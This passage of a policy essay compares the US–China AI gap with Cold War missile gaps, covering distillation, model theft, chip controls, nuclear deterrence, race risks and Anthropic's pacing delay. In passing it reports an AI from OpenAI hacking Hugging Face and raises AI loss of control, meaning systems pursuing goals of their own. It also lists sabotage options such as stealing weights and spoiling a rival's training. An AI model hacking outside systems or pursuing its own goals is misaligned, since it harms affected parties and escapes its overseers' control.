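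The crackdown on distillation is another test of Chhabra's claim. If he is right and the blocking works, new Chinese models should fall further behind until the gap is near 18 months. If the gap stays at six months, either distillation mattered less than he thought or the Chinese companies have found a way around the block. A wider gap would be ambiguous too, because the United States is also restricting chips, which could widen it.

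### Copying a model and keeping pace

Even a correct figure for today's gap would not show whether it will widen or narrow. That depends on how fast each side improves, and a side that can copy a model can't necessarily make better ones as fast as the model's owner does.

Suppose that American developers are 12 months ahead and that Chinese developers, working alone, advance half as fast. That speed is close to Parrack's estimate. He puts America's computing power for AI at about nine times China's, and a leading American company's at about 3.5 times its Chinese counterpart's, which may make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast. The table shows the gap in months under different assumptions about copying and speed.

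| Chinese developers | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at half speed and copy nothing | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Steal the best American model once, then work at half speed | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Work at full speed and copy nothing | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Work at half speed, but distil every six months to within 3 months of the lead | 3 | 3–6 | 3–6 |

The theft closes the whole gap at once, but the thief falls behind again and after two years is no closer than a rival who stole nothing and kept pace. Distillation keeps the gap small for as long as access lasts, but never closes it completely, because there has to be a better model to learn from. Chips differ from both because they raise the speed of progress and so affect every later year. In practice, a stolen model would also raise the thief's speed somewhat, because developers increasingly use AI to do AI research.

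McGuire describes China as staying around six to eight months behind. A steady gap like this could mean that Chinese developers would quickly fall further behind if they lost access to American models, or that they are advancing as fast as the Americans on their own. Measuring the gap in months, however carefully, cannot show which is true.

### The gap if American companies slowed down

The difference became urgent in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies called for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing frontier model development so that safety work can keep up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, published on 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued that the current gap matters less to the decision about pacing than the gap that would remain if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese AI ability into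 a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and similar means.

Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese developers and then work at half speed for a year. If Chinese developers are advancing at full speed on their own, they make 12 months of progress while the Americans make six, and they catch up. If their progress comes entirely from following American models six months later, they slow down too and are still six months behind at the end of the year. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and it would be very useful to know where.

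The more Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, therefore, the less the United States risks by slowing down. Someone who accepts Chhabra's figure of 18 months should worry less about a pause than someone who thinks Z.ai is very good. However, slower progress at the frontier also gives distillers longer to study each model and get closer to it. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation partly because they think it is relatively fixable.

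Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead. American companies have so much more computing power that they could match the speed of Chinese research with a fraction of it and use the rest for safety, security and running the models they already own. But he writes that if China can take a model or the methods behind it overnight, the lead is illusory whether or not anyone slows down. He counts time to improve security among the benefits of slowing down. McGuire wants to widen the lead first by cutting China off from American chips. He doubts that Washington could accept rules that let China catch up while it is so close. Both base their arguments more on chips, which govern the rate of progress, than on the current gap between models.

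### What outsiders can check

American analysts in 1960 had only indirect evidence of Soviet missiles, whereas CAISI had a complete copy of GLM-5.2. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. American intelligence agencies took almost four years to correct the December 1957 forecast of Soviet ICBMs.

Open release also limits the kind of bluff Cummings feared. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at hacking that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) repeated the warning. By October Epoch AI had tested the model and published its own figure of six to seven months behind. Even before a company releases weights, outsiders can test a model through the service it sells, as Artificial Analysis did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas nobody had a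 similar way to test Khrushchev's missiles.

Today's estimates of the AI gap range from about three months to nine, a spread that looks as wide in proportion as some of the disagreements over missiles. But the agencies in 1960 disagreed about a single number that none of them could observe. Much of today's disagreement over AI comes from people measuring different things, and they can repeat one another's tests.

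None of this helps with models that a company or government keeps to itself. Analysts have to reason about those from the number of chips, the size of the staff and the last public model, which is much like estimating Soviet missiles from the capacity of Soviet factories. Their estimates could be too low or too high. China might have a secret model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, or it might have the chips for one but not have built it.

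The gap in military AI is even harder to measure. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 report from a Georgetown University research centre, says that it is hard to tell where either military stands in AI, let alone compare them directly. A good public model doesn't show whether an army has connected it to its sensors and weapons, or whether commanders trust it. Sam Bresnick, who wrote the report, told Lawfare that Americans worry about China catching up, while the Chinese worry that they are still behind and that the gap may be growing. Another CSET study found that Chinese experts tend to overestimate American military AI, sometimes relying on outdated or inaccurate projections, and it compared their discussions to American fears of the missile gap.

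## Would a stolen AI lead matter more than a missile lead?

Theft alone could help China catch up with the United States in AI but not overtake it, because China can only steal models that already exist. In both missile scares, Americans feared that the Soviet Union would have a large advantage, which sounds worse. Losing an AI lead to theft would be more serious only if a lead of a few months in AI matters more than a lead of several hundred missiles did. Some people think it does, while others expect nuclear weapons to limit what any AI lead can achieve. Still others are more afraid of what governments and companies will do to avoid falling behind.

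### Why a small lead might grow

The fullest recent case for protecting the lead is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which describes two possible versions of that year. In the version Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China has no model comparable to the best of them until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by selling them cheaply abroad and deploying them faster at home. Anthropic thinks the United States can secure the longer lead if it acts soon against chip smuggling and distillation.

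Its most concrete argument is about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. With the model's help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Chinese hackers could have used flaws like these before anyone repaired them. A lead of a few months matters a great deal here because it gives defenders time to repair flaws, and a thief who copied a new model would take that time away.

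The argument about repression is weaker. Anthropic fears that AI will let authoritarian governments watch and punish their citizens with fewer human enforcers. But a government can do that with any model that is good enough, even if the United States has a better one, so a longer American lead would only delay it.

Anthropic also claims that a lead in AI is self-reinforcing. More chips let a developer run more experiments, which produce better methods and better models, and those models then do part of the research on their successors. Having a thousand Minuteman missiles, by contrast, did not help anyone design the next missile.

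This claim needs qualifying, because a gap can stay the same in months while growing in ability. Suppose better models double a developer's research speed every year, and a Chinese developer follows exactly the same path six months behind. Two years later it is still six months behind, but those six months contain four times as much progress. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider AIs that do research and speed up development tenfold. A six-month lead would then contain five years of progress at the old pace.

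The Americans need some further advantage for the gap in months to grow too, and chips are the obvious candidate. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Compounding also makes theft more valuable, because a stolen model speeds up the thief's own research as far as the available chips allow.

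*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) argues that AI leads vanish too quickly to be worth much. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. But Abiri's figures end near the gap's narrowest point, and the gap has widened since. They show that a large advantage in chips doesn't guarantee a growing lead. They are weaker evidence on whether a lead would compound, since AI did a much smaller share of AI research in those years than it does now.

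### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

A country whose AI lead grows might still be unable to dictate to a nuclear rival. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. As long as the rival can retaliate, it can refuse demands on whatever it cares about most. To escape retaliation, the leading country would have to destroy nearly all the rival's nuclear weapons, block the orders to fire them, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

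AI could help with each of these. It might detect submarines by combining sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of their wakes. But submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy water that radar can't penetrate, and a single survivor may carry as many as 200 warheads. AI can search satellite images for truck-mounted launchers much faster than human analysts can, but the defender can hang netting over roads and build decoys without advanced AI. A missile defence system that might stop North Korea's small arsenal could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Even killing a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation, since British submarine commanders carry sealed letters that may tell them what to do in that event.

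An attacker would need to be almost perfect, whereas in Nitze's scenario the Soviets had only to destroy most of the silos. If a country had 100 hidden launchers and an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all 100 only 37 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.9 percent chance against each one, and it could never rehearse the attack. AI may also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could improve deception and so keep deterrence intact.

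Winter-Levy and Lalwani grant some important exceptions. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, rivals might have no time to respond. The leader might also improve unseen, by getting more out of intelligence it already collects, and the rival would then never learn that its launchers had become easy to find. One such breakthrough could expose all the launchers at once, and the calculation above would no longer apply. They find attacks on the computer networks that carry nuclear orders the hardest to assess. Winter-Levy calls the periods in which a rival has not yet adapted "windows of vulnerability", the phrase used in the 1970s.

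Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a slower process could have the same result. In his view, a disarming strike has always been possible but too expensive, and by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leader's cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold. In his example, a $10 million interceptor is a bad bargain against a $1 million missile, but a $100,000 interceptor would be a good one.

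The example requires a hundredfold fall in costs, but Pimpale's evidence supports much less. At the two rocket companies he examined, research and administration made up roughly 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the interceptor would still cost more than the missile. He expects savings on parts and production as well, which could bring the total nearer his tenfold estimate. He also assumes that the rival can't make the same savings. A rival only a few months behind, or one that had stolen the leader's model, could make most of them, so theft would reduce this danger.

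Nuclear weapons protect only what a country would risk destruction to defend. They have not protected North Korea from sanctions, and they would not stop a hacking campaign or save a country's software companies from better competitors. In this respect an AI lead could be worth more than a missile lead, because a country can use a better model every day, and not just to fight or threaten a war.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI disputes the idea that the winner of the AI race will rule the world. It argues that the winner will not do so if nuclear deterrence survives, and that if AI destroys deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins. This is a good reply to the most extreme hopes and fears, but it does not address Anthropic's argument about hacking.

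### How fear of losing could do the damage

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry more about the race itself. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they think a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would expose the United States to three dangers: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI.

War could come through misjudgement, because AI is harder to count than missiles and both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. States have also gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either country would do so now: many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They expect the danger to rise if one side's AI is clearly improving itself very quickly.

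Loss of control had no counterpart in the missile scares. Unneeded Minuteman missiles cost money and may have provoked the Soviets, but there was no risk that they would pursue goals of their own. An AI system might pursue goals of its own, and a developer in a hurry has less time to find out whether it will. A country that raced because it overestimated China could therefore suffer a catastrophe even if China took no action against it.

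Fear of China already serves as an argument against safety rules. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulations. Abiri points out that giving up safety for speed makes sense only if three things are all true: the resulting lead lasts, rules slow developers down substantially, and being first adds more to national security than careless development takes away. If each had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the probability that the trade is worthwhile would be one in eight.

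Abiri thinks all three are false. His claim that rules often help companies innovate is the least convincing, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, and rules for AI could be more or less of a burden.

Anthropic agrees that a close race is bad for safety. It expects companies with a rival just behind them to release models sooner and test them less, and gives this as a reason for wanting a longer lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in 2024 that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would do so, and they fear that if it raced ahead, it would push China to race too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how Beijing would react.

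They see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence now. They find neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor public talk in Beijing of getting there first. Chinese leaders do see a competition, though. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. Outsiders may find it hard to tell a country that wants good chips and successful companies from one sprinting to superintelligence. As with the unphotographed missile bases of 1960, the lack of evidence is a stronger reason to doubt a very large secret project, which would need enormous numbers of chips, than a small one.

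Beliefs can also change nuclear policy before any new weapon exists. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, offers a theory of how beliefs about technological progress affect how much risk governments will take in using AI in their nuclear forces. Pimpale expects governments that fear for their deterrent to rely more on launching before enemy warheads land. The United States did the same during the window of vulnerability scare, when it feared for its missile silos.

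### Deterrence by sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, accept that states will compete and look for a way to make the competition stable. They argue that no great power will let a rival pursue a monopoly on superintelligence unopposed, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeded and endanger everyone if it lost control. They predict that other states will sabotage any such project, and that the threat of sabotage should deter anyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

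They describe the possible attacks as a ladder:

1. Spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Stealing model weights, or secretly spoiling the training of a new model.
3. Openly hacking data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Bombing those data centres or power plants.
5. Attacking many data centres at once, or threatening targets unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments limit escalation by stating in advance what they would do, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect those centres.

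They therefore want security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but think that keeping out a superpower is implausible and would be unwise to attempt. It could take years and would mean removing Chinese nationals, who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. A sealed-off project would also look like a bid for dominance and invite attack.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A state can retaliate after nuclear weapons have landed, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, so it must act on an estimate of what its rival is about to build. Mistaken estimates of this kind helped win support for a missile programme during the missile gap, and under a system of mutual sabotage they could lead to an attack on a data centre.

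Rendall and colleagues add that nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project. Sabotage would be even less useful after a theft, because a thief can keep copies of the weights in many places. The inspections are the most promising part of the plan, since they would make a mistaken attack less likely.

### The three cases side by side

| | Missile gap | Window of vulnerability | AI gap |
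|---|---|---|---|
| What people counted | Soviet ICBMs expected in future years | American silos that Soviet missiles could destroy | Months between the best American and Chinese models |
| Could the rival hide it? | Yes, until satellites photographed the bases | It could hide accuracy, but not the number of missiles | It can hide secret models and stolen weights, but not released models |
| Does a lead compound? | No | No | Perhaps, if AI speeds up AI research |
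| Does retaliation offset it? | Probably, though many bombers were exposed | Yes, through submarines and bombers | For threats to a country's survival, but not for hacking or trade |
| Who gains from alarm? | The Air Force, missile makers, Kennedy and, for a time, Khrushchev | Opponents of détente and the services that wanted new missiles | AI companies that want lighter rules or protection from Chinese rivals |

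Neither missile scare was about theft, which is the biggest difference from the AI case. Once satellites had photographed the Soviet bases, Americans could be confident that no large Soviet force would appear within weeks. But a correct estimate of the AI gap can be wrong a day later if someone copies the best American model.

The atomic bomb is a closer precedent for a stolen AI lead. Soviet spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. Most American forecasts had put the first Soviet test later, and in July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. Americans underestimated their rival in this case of real theft, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the missile scares alone that they overestimate their rivals.

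Historians usually estimate that spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two in building the atomic bomb, so theft explains only part of the four-year error in American forecasts of the first Soviet test. The forecasters had also underestimated what the Soviets could do on their own. People who attribute Chinese AI mainly to distillation may be underestimating Chinese researchers in the same way.

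*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews the lessons scholars have drawn from nuclear history. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving little time for safety work, so he rejects plans that postpone it until just before a developer reaches very powerful AI.

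The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years and was a much greater lead than 12 or 24 months in AI, yet the United States gained surprisingly little from it. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not use it to attack the Soviet Union, partly because American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a preemptive strike. The monopoly also failed to produce an agreement when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan. Hatz reports the view that the Soviets refused because they thought the plan would make American dominance permanent, and that a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. This is some evidence against Anthropic's expectation that talks with China on AI safety will go best when the United States is far ahead. It is only one case, but a rival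 far behind has an obvious reason to refuse an agreement that would keep it there.

### Security, chips and speed

Suppose American companies work faster and gain *s* months of extra progress. A share *f* of it reaches China, and Chinese developers respond by speeding up enough to gain *r* months. The American lead then changes by

s × (1 − f) − r

In an invented example, the Americans gain six months, two-thirds of that gain leaks to China, and the Chinese response is worth another two months. The American lead doesn't change, and both countries reach more dangerous AI sooner. If better security cut the leak to one-third, the same effort would add two months to the lead. Racing with poor security can therefore be self-defeating, even before counting any loss of safety.

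The next table compares security with racing under four beliefs about Chinese AI.

| If Chinese developers are... | Better security | Faster American development |
|---|---|---|
| dependent on American work | Widens the lead | Gives them better models to copy |
| keeping pace on their own | Hardly changes the gap, but keeps dangerous models from thieves | May preserve the lead, unless China speeds up too |
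| secretly ahead | Protects whatever they still lack | Has its strongest case |
| falling behind | Helps to keep them behind | Extends a lead that is already growing |

Security does some good in every row. Racing is clearly useful only in the third row, though it may also help in the second, and it risks a loss of control in all four. McNamara faced a similar choice in 1961. Hiding missiles in submarines was worthwhile whether the Soviets had four ICBMs or 400, but the value of the last 400 Minuteman missiles depended on how many the Soviets went on to build.

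Hendrycks and colleagues raise serious objections to tighter security, but these apply mainly to sealing off a whole project and dismissing its foreign staff. Other steps are much less disruptive. Companies can put several layers of defence around the weights and limit how many people can access them, and governments can warn companies about foreign hackers' methods. Anthropic also wants Congress to state clearly that large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts is illegal, and to let companies share information about it. These measures don't threaten China in the way that counterforce missiles threatened Soviet silos.

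Export controls fall between security and racing. They slow the rival's own work, so copying can't fully undo them, but they hurt China directly and give it a reason to build its own chips. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's chip industry can catch up soon. The controls also have gaps. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese companies can rent them in foreign data centres. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close that loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has itself loosened the controls by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Closing these gaps would probably do more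 for the American lead than asking American developers to hurry.

It is hard for one company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that all the companies might be safer if everyone slowed down, but each would lose ground by going first. After OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace themselves. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be best to start with domestic regulation. That would apply to all the American companies, leaving only foreign competitors to worry about.

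Anthropic has proposed a global arrangement for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on the treaties that limited intermediate-range missiles. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said that the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told the magazine he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's earlier, temporary slowdown was a good first step, but that the whole industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

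### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. According to Abiri, Amodei had told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries who did not share American values.

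The delay conflicts with that view less than it seems to. Six weeks is between a sixth and a half of the estimated AI gap, but the national lead would shrink by that much only if every leading American company stopped while Chinese developers kept working at full speed. Only Anthropic stopped, and it continued its smaller-scale research. It is more likely to lose ground to OpenAI and Google than the United States is to lose ground to China. Fear of China is therefore a poor argument against a short delay by one company, though it would be a better argument against a long delay by all the leading American companies.

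Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it has better filters against misuse. This should protect the models from distillation by Chinese developers, who need access to a model to query it, although Anthropic did not present it as a defence against distillation.

The delay could even protect the American lead if it makes theft less likely. Suppose a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. If the delay shortens that lead by a full six weeks, it has to lower the chance of theft by about 23 percentage points to make up for the loss, which is a lot to expect from six weeks of work. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If it shortens the lead by just as little, lowering the chance of theft by less than two percentage points would be enough.
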